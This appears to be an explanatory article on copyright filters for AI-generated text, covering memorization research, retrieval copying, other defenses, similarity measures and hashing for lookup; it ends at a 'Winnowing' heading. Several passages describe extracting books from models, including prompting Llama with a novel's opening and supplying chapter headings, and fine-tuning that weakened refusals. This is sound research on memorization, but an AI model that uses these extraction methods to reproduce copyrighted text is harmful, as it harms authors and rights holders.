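# Copyright filters on AI-generated text: checking output against known works

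## Why AI-generated text is checked against existing works

A copyright filter for AI-generated text is a program that compares a language model's output with a collection of known works and blocks, rewrites or labels the passages that match. AI companies use these filters because a model can reproduce parts of its training data, the text it learned from.

The best-documented case concerns *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, the first few characters of the novel, "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model generated fifty tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and they dropped the oldest text from the prompt as new text came in. After the first several pages, the model was working from its own output. It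 tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they supplied the next chapter heading. The model produced the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match with the original. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics.

This is an extreme result. The same team tested 200 books on 14 models and found that most of the models had retained little or nothing of most of the books. They could recover less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, from any model. But Harry Potter is not the only example. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) shows a model continuing the opening line of *The Fellowship of the Ring* with Tolkien's own next words. More than a hundred pending lawsuits in the United States and elsewhere assert that generative AI infringes copyright, according to the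 count used in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), and a growing number of them concern the models' output.

### How a model comes to repeat a text

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the text so far, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats the process. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit that a group of authors brought against the company, gives an example. After "drink red wine with", a model might assign a probability of 35 percent to "chicken" and 20 percent to "beef".

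Those probabilities come from training. The training software gives the model an excerpt, has it predict the next word, and compares the prediction with the actual next word. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual word slightly more probable. It repeats this millions of times with different excerpts. It never saves a book as a separate item. Lemley and Cooper describe the weights as a store of statistical relationships, quite different from a familiar database.

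These relationships usually leave many continuations open, but in some text each word nearly determines the next. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes a small test using the linguist Noam Chomsky's grammatical but meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the word "Colorless", it assigned "green" a probability of 20 percent, and it assigned every later word in the sentence more than 90 percent. The model had encoded this particular sentence, since general knowledge of English does not lead anyone from "Colorless green" to "ideas".

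Researchers use "memorization" as a technical term for the encoding of specific training passages in a model's weights, without implying that the model has a mind. Regurgitation is output that reproduces memorized text word for word or nearly so.

A long passage comes out intact only if the right token is very probable at every single step, because the probabilities multiply:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

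If a model gives each correct token a 90 percent probability, it reproduces a fifty-token passage in full about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if its probability reached 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. They ran the same test on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no fifty-token passage in it reached even 10⁻¹³ percent. The gap is too wide for luck to explain the Harry Potter result.

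What makes a passage likely to end up on the wrong side of that gap? The classic measurements are those of Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They fed models the beginnings of passages from the training data and checked whether the next fifty tokens came out exactly. Three things raised the rate:

- **Model size.** Within one family of models, a tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points. Larger models might simply guess better, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an OpenAI model family with different training data. It completed about 6 percent of the passages, against 40 percent for a model of similar size that had trained on them.
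- **Duplication.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data. The rate then climbed steadily with the number of copies, which ran up to 900.
- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model completed 33 percent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 percent after one of 450.

The sample deliberately contained many repeated passages, so these percentages show the direction of each effect but are a poor guide to how much of an ordinary training set a model memorizes. Later work mostly confirms those directions. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, also found more memorization with longer prompts and, except in one model family of a different design, with larger models. In the book experiments by Cooper and colleagues, 50-token prompts recovered about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and 800-token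 prompts recovered nearly four fifths. Models of similar size from different developers can memorize very different amounts. The same Llama model yielded 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while models of about the same size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba yielded 4 and 6 percent.

The works that models reproduce are often famous because famous passages are duplicated in the training data. A model meets "the grass is always greener" and "four score and seven years ago" in countless texts, and it meets a much-quoted passage from a bestseller in many reviews, blog posts and excerpts. Training strengthens all of these sequences because they are repeated, and nothing in the order of the words shows who owns them. OpenAI concedes in its brief that nothing in the process lets a model separate patterns that belong to the language from patterns that exist because a copyrighted work is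 popular. As a litigant, OpenAI benefits from presenting memorization as a side effect of fame, but independent evidence supports it on this point. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could still complete four short stretches of the book, including quotations from the King James Bible and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, which it had very probably learned from other sources.

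### Copying from the weights and copying from retrieved documents

Chatbots can also copy text they haven't memorized, because many of them look things up before they answer. The Copyright Office describes what happens when a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. The model writes search queries, a search engine runs them, and the system adds the full text of the top results to the prompt, including articles from CBS and Billboard. The model then uses those articles to answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes such a system as having two memories: the knowledge in the model's weights and an external collection of texts.

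A model can repeat three paragraphs of a Billboard article without having seen the article in training. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, describes a complaint CNN filed against the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026. According to CNN, Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article while the same screen showed a request to subscribe. Users can also supply the text themselves. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the example of a prompt that says "Repeat after me", followed by the first sentence of Harry Potter. Any good chatbot will do this, and its answer is no evidence of what the weights contain.

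Copying text from the prompt may be easier for a model than recalling it from its weights. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) gave three small models a question with a false answer in the prompt, then altered the models' internal signals to push them towards copying that answer or recalling the true one. A weak push induced copying. Inducing recall took a push ten times as strong, which worked only at one point in the input and tended to make the output less fluent. The answers were a few words long, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for whole paragraphs.

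The two kinds of copying look alike but need different remedies. Text regurgitated from the weights traces back to the training data and the model, while text reproduced from a fetched page traces back, as Rijo notes, to the crawler, the index and the product built around them. Cleaning up the training data does not stop a system from copying an article it has just downloaded. A filter that checks only against works from the training data would also miss that article, unless the system also compares its answer with the documents it has just fetched.

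### The other defenses, and what the filter adds

Before any filter runs, developers try to reduce memorization by deleting extra copies of repeated passages from the training data. OpenAI says it has done this since GPT-2 in 2019 and has also removed near-duplicates since GPT-3. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), deduplication can reduce memorization by up to ten times. It does not solve the problem completely, since Carlini and colleagues still found some memorization of passages with only a few copies. During training, OpenAI avoids reusing an excerpt until the model has been through the rest of the data, and uses standard techniques that discourage the model from fitting details peculiar to single examples.

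After the main training, refusal training teaches the model to recognize and decline requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI calls the results enormously successful, based on its own internal evaluations. Outsiders have found the method less consistent across the industry. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial chatbots from 2025, and two of them continued a copyrighted book from its opening when simply asked to. Further training can also weaken refusals. Cooper describes an experiment in which colleagues trained ChatGPT further through OpenAI's public interface and could then extract pieces of *New York Times* articles.

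Providers add system instructions, hidden text placed before the user's message that directs the model away from certain outputs. These are easy to change, but they work only as far as the model follows them. Some systems screen the user's prompt before the model receives it. Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers could also limit the length of prompts, since long excerpts bring out the most memorized text, but this would hinder everyone who has a long document to discuss.

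A newer method from He and colleagues acts as each token is chosen. It pairs the main model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and limits how far the combined probabilities may stray from those of the small model. If the prompt is a famous opening line, the limit is tighter from the start. In their tests, the method removed up to 75 percent of the measurable excess copying and slowed generation modestly. It needs access to both models' token probabilities, and some copying remains.

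The U.S. Copyright Office concludes of guardrails, including output filters, that "none of these approaches is infallible". The case for adding a filter is that it fails in different ways from the other guardrails. Clean data, refusals and system instructions make a copied passage less likely. An output filter examines the words the model has produced and can catch a passage whether it came from the weights, a fetched page or a clever prompt. OpenAI describes its filter, which uses a compact lookup table called a Bloom filter, as a "fail-safe" behind its other measures.

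However, the filter is part of the service, not the model, so anyone who downloads Llama's weights can run them without a filter. The Harry Potter experiment ran them this way.

### Similarity checking is not AI-writing detection

An output filter is easy to confuse with an AI-writing detector, which some teachers use on homework. A detector estimates whether a machine or a person wrote a text, often as a probability. It bases the estimate on features of the text itself, such as how predictable the word choice is, and doesn't compare the text with a library of works.

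A similarity checker points to the matching passages in a text and an earlier work, so anyone can compare them side by side. Plagiarism services that compare student essays with an archive of earlier writing work this way, and so do output filters. An AI-text detector instead judges whether a human or a machine wrote the text. If a student copies out a page of Dickens, a similarity checker with Dickens in its archive will flag the page, while an accurate detector will report a human author. If a chatbot writes a new poem about a cat, the checker should find no match and the detector should report a machine author. When a chatbot reproduces a passage from a novel, it hardly makes sense to ask whether a human or a machine wrote it, because a novelist composed the words and a machine output them.

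### What a match leaves open

A filter compares output with a collection of existing works, called its reference corpus. Any two English texts share some words, so the filter needs a threshold, the length or degree of overlap at which it flags a passage. If the threshold is too low, the filter flags innocent phrases (false positives), and if it is too high, the filter misses copied passages (false negatives). The filter also misses passages copied from works that aren't in the corpus, whatever the threshold.

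Whether a text matches a known work depends partly on how a match is defined. Someone has to decide whether a changed comma or a swapped name breaks the match, and how long the shared run of words must be. Once those choices are made, a computer can check whether the text matches.

It is harder to tell whether a match means anything. Cooper gives the example of "two cups on the table", which might come from a particular novel or from anyone describing a kitchen. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of coincidence by having a model called OLMo 2 continue Wikipedia passages and counting how often it got the next ten tokens exactly right. It did so about a quarter as often for passages outside its training data as for passages inside it. The model could not have memorized passages it was never trained on, so roughly a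 quarter of its apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they treat it as evidence of memorization. A filter's operator has a different purpose and may well choose another threshold, since a songwriter can have reason to object to the copying of a much shorter line.

Comparing words cannot settle whether the output is unlawful. The Gettysburg Address will match perfectly, but anyone may print it. A page from a recent novel will also match, but the user may hold a license, or the copying may qualify as fair use, the US defense for some unlicensed copying. A filter that looks for identical runs of words can also miss altered copies entirely, even though copyright covers those that remain substantially similar to the original, as the Copyright Office points out.

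## What counts as a match between two texts

A filter needs a rule for deciding when two passages are close enough to count as a match, and a rule that catches every exact copy can miss every rewritten passage. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) used eight such rules together to test ways of stopping a model from reproducing particular books and news articles. They distinguished exact copies, near-duplicates with a few words swapped ("sibling" for "sister"), and rewritten passages that keep the meaning.

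An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a novel contains this sentence of 25 words:

> The lighthouse keeper carried his old brass lantern down the narrow stairs each night and counted the ships that passed before the fog came in.

A chatbot might output the sentence exactly, or in one of these versions:

- Three words changed: "The lighthouse keeper carried his *heavy* brass lantern down the narrow stairs each *evening* and counted the ships that passed before the *mist* came in."
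- Paraphrase: "Every evening the man who tended the light took a battered lamp down the tight staircase and tallied passing vessels until the mist rolled in."
- Translation: "Chaque nuit, le gardien du phare descendait l'étroit escalier avec sa vieille lanterne de laiton et comptait les navires qui passaient avant l'arrivée du brouillard."

The calculations below compare words and ignore capital letters and punctuation.

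### Runs of identical words

The strictest common measure is the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of words that occurs in both texts. Ahmed and colleagues divide it by the length of the source passage to get a score between 0 and 1:

score = (words in the longest shared run) / (words in the source passage)

The exact copy has a run of 25 words, so its score is 1. The three changes break the sentence into runs of 5, 7, 8 and 2 words. The longest is "and counted the ships that passed before the", so the score drops to 8/25, or 0.32, although 22 of the 25 words are still in place. The paraphrase shares only "down the" with the original, and the translation shares no words with it.

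One changed word in the middle of a long passage can halve this score. To reduce the problem, He and colleagues also add up the lengths of all copied runs of at least six words. By this count, the altered sentence has 15 copied words, in runs of 7 and 8.

### Shared n-grams

Another approach cuts both texts into n-grams, overlapping runs of n consecutive words, and counts how many they have in common. The 3-grams of the invented sentence begin "the lighthouse keeper", "lighthouse keeper carried", "keeper carried his", and there are 23 of them. Containment is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the source:

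containment = (n-grams in both texts) / (n-grams in the output)

Jaccard similarity divides the same count by the number of different n-grams in the two texts together:

Jaccard = (n-grams in both texts) / (n-grams in either text)

Changing one word changes up to three 3-grams. The altered sentence keeps 14 of the original 23, so its containment is 0.61. The two versions together contain 32 distinct 3-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 14/32, or 0.44. The paraphrase and the translation score 0 on both measures.

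For a filter, containment is usually more useful than Jaccard similarity, because the output is often much shorter than the work it copies. If a chatbot outputs one sentence from a novel of 100,000 words, the containment is 1, but the Jaccard similarity is about 0.0002 because nearly all the novel's n-grams are missing from the output. Jaccard similarity works better for passages of about the same length. He et al. use it for such passages, with 3-grams and MinHash, which estimates the similarity without comparing every n-gram.

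A larger n makes the comparison stricter. With 5-grams, the containment of the altered sentence falls to 8/21, or 0.38. With 9-grams it is 0, because no unchanged run is longer than eight words. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) chose runs of ten tokens for an experimental filter to balance false positives against missed copies.

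### Counting the edits

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A program computes it by filling in a table. The entry D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other:

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, and D(i−1, j−1) + c

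Here c is 0 if word i of the first text is the same as word j of the second, and 1 otherwise. The last entry in the table is the answer, which is 3 for the altered sentence, 23 for the paraphrase and 25 for the translation.

A simpler related measure, Hamming distance, compares the texts position by position and counts the mismatches. For the altered sentence, it is also 3. But if the chatbot had only dropped the word "old", every later word would shift by one place and count as a mismatch, while the edit distance would be 1.

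*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a 50-token output as near-verbatim if it is within five edits of the original. An early Llama model had a 14 percent chance of producing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly and at least a 71 percent chance of producing it within five edits. For Wikipedia passages in the training data of the largest OLMo 2 model, allowing five edits raised the share that counted as extractable from 1.4 to 2.6 percent. The share stayed close to zero for passages outside the training data, so at this length the looser rule added real copies and hardly any coincidental matches.

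To catch near-copies, a filter has to measure how far the output is from the original text, because there are too many possible near-copies to store and check for exact matches. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two substituted tokens.

The longest common subsequence, which is closely related to edit distance, is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The altered sentence shares a subsequence of 22 words with the original. The paraphrase shares one of 6 words ("the", "down", "the", "and", "the", "in"), which is very little evidence of copying. Researchers abbreviate both this measure and the longest common substring as LCS, and they don't always distinguish the two. Wei and colleagues list the longest common *subsequence* as a measure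 of exact matching, while He and colleagues, who follow their implementation, describe an unbroken run of words.

Because gaps can be anywhere, a long common subsequence may consist of scattered small words. In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) therefore also require the two words before any mismatch to be the same in both texts. Under this rule, "one green apple" is similar to "one green banana" but not to "two green bananas". The altered lighthouse sentence meets the condition at all three changes, so the whole sentence counts as a single match. The rule suits language models, which the researchers expected to replace or vary whole words more often than misspell them.

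### BLEU and ROUGE

Much of the work on copying uses two older scores from language research, BLEU and ROUGE. Researchers developed BLEU to grade machine translations and ROUGE to grade summaries. Both scores compare a machine's text with one written by a person.

ROUGE-1 counts shared single words in any order. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, and *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) gives its simplest form:

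ROUGE-L = (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the reference text)

The altered sentence scores 22/25, or 0.88, on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The paraphrase scores 0.28 on ROUGE-1 and 0.24 on ROUGE-L. Some researchers average each score with the corresponding share of the output, but the result is the same here because all the versions have 25 words.

BLEU combines the shares of the output's single words, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams that occur in the reference:

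BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The full formula also penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. For the altered sentence, the four shares are 22/25, 18/24, 14/23 and 11/22, and the score is 0.67. A paraphrase that shares no run of four words scores 0, unless the program adds a small correction.

Ippolito and colleagues treated a BLEU score above 0.75 as approximate memorization, so a sentence with three changes in 25 words would not have qualified. They chose the figure by looking at examples and warned that it could overcount or undercount. ROUGE thresholds vary even more. A paper by He and colleagues reports how many outputs score above 0.4 on ROUGE-L. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at 0.8 for what they call literal copying. An output that scores 0.6 therefore counts as copying under the first threshold but not the second.

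### Comparing meanings

All the measures so far depend on shared words. To detect a paraphrase, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of several hundred numbers. Its training gives passages with similar meanings similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists u and v when a program treats them as arrows in space:

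cosine(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the passages are unrelated. An exact copy scores 1 with any embedding model. The altered sentence should score nearly as high, and a paraphrase usually scores well above an unrelated sentence. The French version will score high only if the model's training covered both languages. Exact values vary by model, so a threshold chosen for one may be useless for another.

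The table shows which version each measure would flag. The ROUGE and BLEU cutoffs are the published ones just mentioned, plus a cutoff of 0.4 for ROUGE-1, also from He and colleagues. The limit of three edits is the five-in-fifty allowance scaled down to 25 words, or about 34 tokens. The first three cutoffs are illustrative.

| Measure | Cutoff | Exact copy | Three words changed | Paraphrase | Translation |
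|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest common substring | 10 words | 25, flagged | 8, missed | 2, missed | 0, missed |
| 3-gram containment | 0.5 | 1.00, flagged | 0.61, flagged | 0, missed | 0, missed |
| 3-gram Jaccard similarity | 0.5 | 1.00, flagged | 0.44, missed | 0, missed | 0, missed |
| Edit distance | 3 edits or fewer | 0, flagged | 3, flagged | 23, missed | 25, missed |
| ROUGE-L | 0.8 | 1.00, flagged | 0.88, flagged | 0.24, missed | 0, missed |
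| BLEU | 0.75 | 1.00, flagged | 0.67, missed | 0, missed | 0, missed |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.4 | 1.00, flagged | 0.88, flagged | 0.28, missed | 0, missed |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | depends on the model | flagged | flagged | usually flagged | flagged only by a multilingual model |

Lowering the ROUGE-1 cutoff to 0.25 would catch the paraphrase, but only because both it and the original contain "the", "down", "and" and "in". A lot of unrelated prose contains those words too.

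The choice of measure can also decide which anti-copying method looks best. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) compared several methods by how often each beat a randomly chosen rival. In a test with news articles and a Llama 3 model, blocking copied n-grams won 70.6 percent of the time on 3-gram-style overlap measured with MinHash, ahead of the paper's own method at 68.6 percent. On embedding similarity, the paper's method won 73.5 percent of the time and n-gram blocking won 60.1 percent.

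Embeddings carry a different risk, which is matching texts that are similar in meaning but not copied. Two reporters at the same press conference will write similar articles independently. A filter that blocked everything close in meaning to one article would also block other accounts of the same news. Wei and colleagues similarly require that a model prevented from reproducing an article still be able to state the facts in it, for example that Barack Obama was the 44th president.

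Detecting paraphrases is still hard, even when it is the only task. PAN, a long-running series of research competitions in text analysis, revived its plagiarism task in 2025 with passages rewritten by language models. The winning entry on the leaderboard of PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection* used an older, simple kind of embedding. It found half of the plagiarized text, and slightly less than half of what it flagged was plagiarized. An entry with a different embedding model found 57 percent of the plagiarized text, but only a third of what it flagged was plagiarized.

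The organizers later judged the 2025 task unrealistic. For the next edition they planned to have models write whole documents from one or more sources, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026). They also noted that the exact boundaries of a copied passage matter less when so little wording is shared. The first job is to find which source a document came from. Among the baselines in PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026*, embeddings did worse at this than BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. BM25 scored 0.83 and embeddings 0.69 on how high the first correct source ranked, where 1 means it was always at the top. Rewritten documents probably keep many of their sources' names and technical terms. At least one team combined the two approaches, judging by the titles in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026).

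### Case, punctuation and the unit of comparison

Before comparing two texts, most programs normalize them by removing differences that don't matter to the comparison. They may convert the text to lowercase, delete punctuation, and reduce line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces. He et al. lowercase their texts and, for ROUGE, also apply stemming, which reduces related words to a common stem. "Passing" and "passed" both become "pass", for example. Stemming raises the ROUGE-1 score of the lighthouse paraphrase from 0.28 to 0.32.

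Models often reproduce text with small differences. Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that passed their test for Llama 2 70B only when they allowed a few edits. In four fifths of these, the model could not have produced the exact wording under their settings. Typical differences included spacing around punctuation, such as "money— that" for "money—that". An exact comparison treats those as different texts, but a program that first strips punctuation and spacing would match them with no risk of confusing two different sentences.

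Heavier normalization is riskier because stemming can merge words with different meanings, and deleting line breaks removes part of a poem's form. Computer code needs its own rules. Ippolito and colleagues showed that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, would output a famous function with the variable names in French, which its filter did not recognize as a match. A filter could replace every variable name with the same placeholder before comparing, but then many ordinary functions would look alike.

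The size of a difference also depends on whether it is measured in words or characters. If one edition of the novel prints "light-house" instead of "lighthouse", one word in a sentence of 25 has changed, or 4 percent. The same change inserts one character in a sentence of 143, or 0.7 percent. Character counts therefore give less weight to spelling variants and typing errors, while word counts give a change from "color" to "colour" the same weight as a change from "old" to "heavy".

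Tokens are convenient because the model already works in them, but they make exact matching fragile. Most models use different tokens for a word depending on whether it is capitalized or has a space before it. A rare name may take several tokens, so replacing one name can count as several edits. Comparing two published results requires checking which unit each one uses, since a run of 50 tokens is a good deal shorter than a run of 50 words.

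### Measuring copying across a whole book

A single similarity score is not much help when a model produces thousands of words, because the output may follow a book for three pages, switch to new text, and then return to the book. Ahmed and colleagues designed near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, for this situation. It measures the share of a book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact passages.

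The program first finds the longest run of words shared by the book and the output. It then searches the text before that run and the text after it in the same way, and keeps going until nothing matches. The result is a list of identical blocks that appear in the same order in both texts.

A single changed word splits a copied passage into two blocks, so the program next merges neighbors. Two blocks become one if the gap between them is short in both texts and about equally long. The second condition keeps the program from joining passages that come from different places. Finally, it discards blocks that are too short. It merges and filters twice, with these settings:

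| | Longest gap it will bridge | Largest difference between the two gaps | Shortest block it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
| Second pass | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

It then adds up the matched words in the remaining blocks:

nv-recall = (matched words in the remaining blocks) / (words in the book)

The altered lighthouse sentence starts as four blocks of 5, 7, 8 and 2 words, with one-word gaps between them. The first pass merges them into a block of 22 words, since words in the gaps aren't counted. This block is long enough to pass the first filter, but the second filter removes it, as it would remove an exact copy of the sentence. If the chatbot had copied five such sentences in a row, each with three changes like these, the merged block would have 110 matched words and would count as a match.

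The researchers set these limits to avoid false claims of copying, so the measure misses some real copying. Passages in the wrong order may not match, and a passage that the model repeats counts only once. If a copied passage has many small changes, the first filter may discard its pieces before the second pass can join them.

The measure is also a poor fit for a filter because it gives the share of the book that was copied, rather than the share of the chatbot's answer that is copied text. A 120-word extract from a 100,000-word novel has an nv-recall of 0.12 percent even if the answer contains nothing else. A filter could use the same blocks and divide by the length of the answer, though a 100-word minimum would be too high for most chatbot replies.

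### Copied characters and plots

A story can follow a novel closely without repeating any of its sentences. Chen and colleagues call this non-literal copying, and their benchmark CopyBench was an early attempt to measure it in language models. They quote a 1930 US court decision which held that protection can't be limited to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Courts test such cases for substantial similarity, which CopyBench only roughly approximates.

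To measure literal copying, the researchers gave each model 200 words from one of 16 novels and used ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the novel's next 50 words. For non-literal copying, they used 118 novels with plot summaries in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides. GPT-4 picked out about twenty important events from each summary, and the researchers collected the characters' names. They gave a model the beginning of a story based on one of the events and asked it to write an original story. Another language model checked which of the listed events occurred in the result, and a simple text search looked for the names, leaving out any that were already in the prompt. The benchmark reports the share of stories with more than five of the events and the share with more than three of the characters.

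One Llama 3 70B story in the paper shares three events and five characters with the first Harry Potter novel. It counts as character copying but is below the threshold for event copying. Human annotators checked a sample of the automatic scores. Their agreement with the name search was 0.96 and with the event check 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

In tests of older models, literal copying rose from 0.2 percent in the 8B version of Llama 3 to 10.5 percent in the 70B version. Character copying rose from 4.5 to 15.6 percent, and event copying more than doubled. GPT-4 did less literal copying than GPT-3.5 but more non-literal copying. Blocking n-grams during generation reduced literal copying but did not change non-literal copying.

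CopyBench's name search misses renamed characters. If a model retells *Harry Potter* with a hero called Thomas, the search will find no copied characters. The event list is better at catching such a retelling, but it cannot separate a distinctive plot from a stock one, such as an orphan discovering a hidden talent.

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) give a language model two texts and detailed instructions for comparing them. Six of the evaluations cover writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, the sequence of scenes and the fictional world. The other four cover reasons a similarity might be allowed, such as parody, quotation or elements that belong to the genre. Each evaluation has several parts. For narrative voice, for example, the model compares point of view, the narrator's distance from the characters and four other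 features, then combines the results into one of five scores: 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

Scharrenberg and Sun based the weights on their reading of European law and literary theory. Point of view and distance together make up about 45 percent of the score for narrative voice, and the way the narrator addresses the reader makes up about 5 percent. They describe the weights and the spacing of the scores as heuristic and say that legal experts still need to validate the results. They tested the system on small Llama models before and after further training on translated Dutch literature. The training increased the similarity scores in all six areas. But the models' output was already noticeably similar in style to the books before this training, so a moderate score can reflect ordinary literary prose. Anyone using such a score as a filter would first have to measure how similar unrelated novels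 score against each other.

### How long a match has to be

Even for exact copying, researchers disagree about how long a passage must be to count as a match. The table lists several published thresholds in order and shows whether an exact copy of the 25-word lighthouse sentence would reach them. The conversions are approximate and use the sentence's average word length.

| Threshold | In words | Where it comes from | Does the exact copy reach it? |
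|---|---|---|---|
| 6 words | 6 | He and colleagues, shortest run that counts toward total copying | yes |
| 10 tokens | 7 | Ippolito and colleagues, experimental filter | yes |
| 20 words | 20 | Ahmed and colleagues, first filter of nv-recall | yes |
| More than 160 characters | 28 | Mueller and colleagues, borrowed from German law | no |
| 50 tokens | 37 | usual test for memorization | no |
| 50 words | 50 | earlier research on copyright and language models | no |
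| 100 words | 100 | Ahmed and colleagues, second filter of nv-recall | no |

The 50-token convention has the best evidence behind it, but only as a way to rule out coincidence. In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2, coincidence explained about a quarter of the ten-token matches. With fifty tokens, the model completed 0.74 percent of the passages from its training data and 0.04 percent of those believed to be outside it. The second figure came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data. Fifty tokens is therefore long enough to rule out nearly all coincidences. The experiment doesn't show that forty would be too few, or how much copying an author should have to accept.

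Ahmed and colleagues raised the minimum match length to 100 words because they didn't know what was in the training data of the commercial models they tested. They wanted passages so long that memorization was by far the most plausible explanation. Their 20-word filter is about half the length of the usual 50-token test.

The 160-character limit comes from a German law on user-generated content, which presumes, under certain conditions, that people may post extracts of up to that length. A longer extract loses this presumption, but that does not make it illegal. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless presume a violation above 160 characters for their experiment. They also point out that European copyright law sets no minimum length, and that even a short extract can be protected if it is original enough. For the same reasons, they reject the 50-word threshold in earlier research, which was based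 on common practice, not European law.

An operator who wanted to catch single copied sentences would need a threshold well below 50 tokens, and would then need another way to tell a line from a novel apart from a phrase anyone might write.

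## How a passage is looked up in a very large collection

The measures described so far compare two texts. A filter starts with one text, the chatbot's answer, and must check whether any of thousands or billions of others contains part of it. Reading them all is accurate but slow. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 46 terabytes of web text, stored on disks that deliver 1.2 gigabytes a second. At that speed, reading the collection once takes more than ten hours, but a chatbot's user expects a reply within seconds.

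In faster methods, a program goes through the collection once in advance and stores the result in a form it can search quickly. What it stores determines how much memory it needs, which copies it can find and whether it can name the work they came from.

### Turning passages into numbers

The program usually starts by normalizing the text and cutting it into overlapping n-grams. A 500-word answer contains 491 ten-word n-grams. The program then uses a hash function to turn each n-gram into a number. The same text always produces the same number, and a well-designed hash function gives unrelated numbers for texts that differ even slightly. Ten words of English take up nearly 60 bytes, while a typical hash takes up eight.

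The program stores the hashes of the known works in a table arranged by hash value, and records the work and position each hash came from. To check an n-gram from an answer, it computes the n-gram's hash and goes straight to the matching place in the table. This takes about the same time whether the table has a million entries or a billion.

Two different n-grams occasionally get the same hash, which is called a collision. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, computed nearly two billion hashes from half a million web pages. A 32-bit hash has only about four billion possible values, so they used 64-bit hashes to avoid collisions.

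Neighboring n-grams share most of their text, so computing each hash from scratch wastes effort. A rolling hash treats an n-gram as a number in some base b, with its characters c₁ to cₙ as the digits. To move one character along, the program removes the first digit, multiplies by b and adds the new digit:

H(next) = (H − c₁ × b^(n−1)) × b + cₙ₊₁

A program can compute the hash of each n-gram from the hash of the one before it. In base 10, for example, the first three digits of 31415 give 314, and the next three give (314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141. Schleimer and colleagues found that recomputing every hash from scratch made their program more than four times slower for 50-character n-grams.

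Storage is a bigger problem. A new n-gram starts at almost every word, so a table of all the hashes is larger than the text. With eight bytes for each hash and eight for its location, the table for a billion words takes up 16 GB, compared with about 5.7 GB for the text. The program can therefore keep only some of the hashes.

If a filter keeps every tenth hash of an AI's answer and of a known work, one extra word at the start of the answer shifts all the positions, and the two lists may have nothing in common. It is better to keep the hashes that are divisible by some number, such as 50, because that choice depends only on the words. But nothing limits the gap between kept hashes. In a set of web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a gap of almost 30,000 characters. A chatbot could copy several thousand words from such a gap without a match.

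### Winnowing

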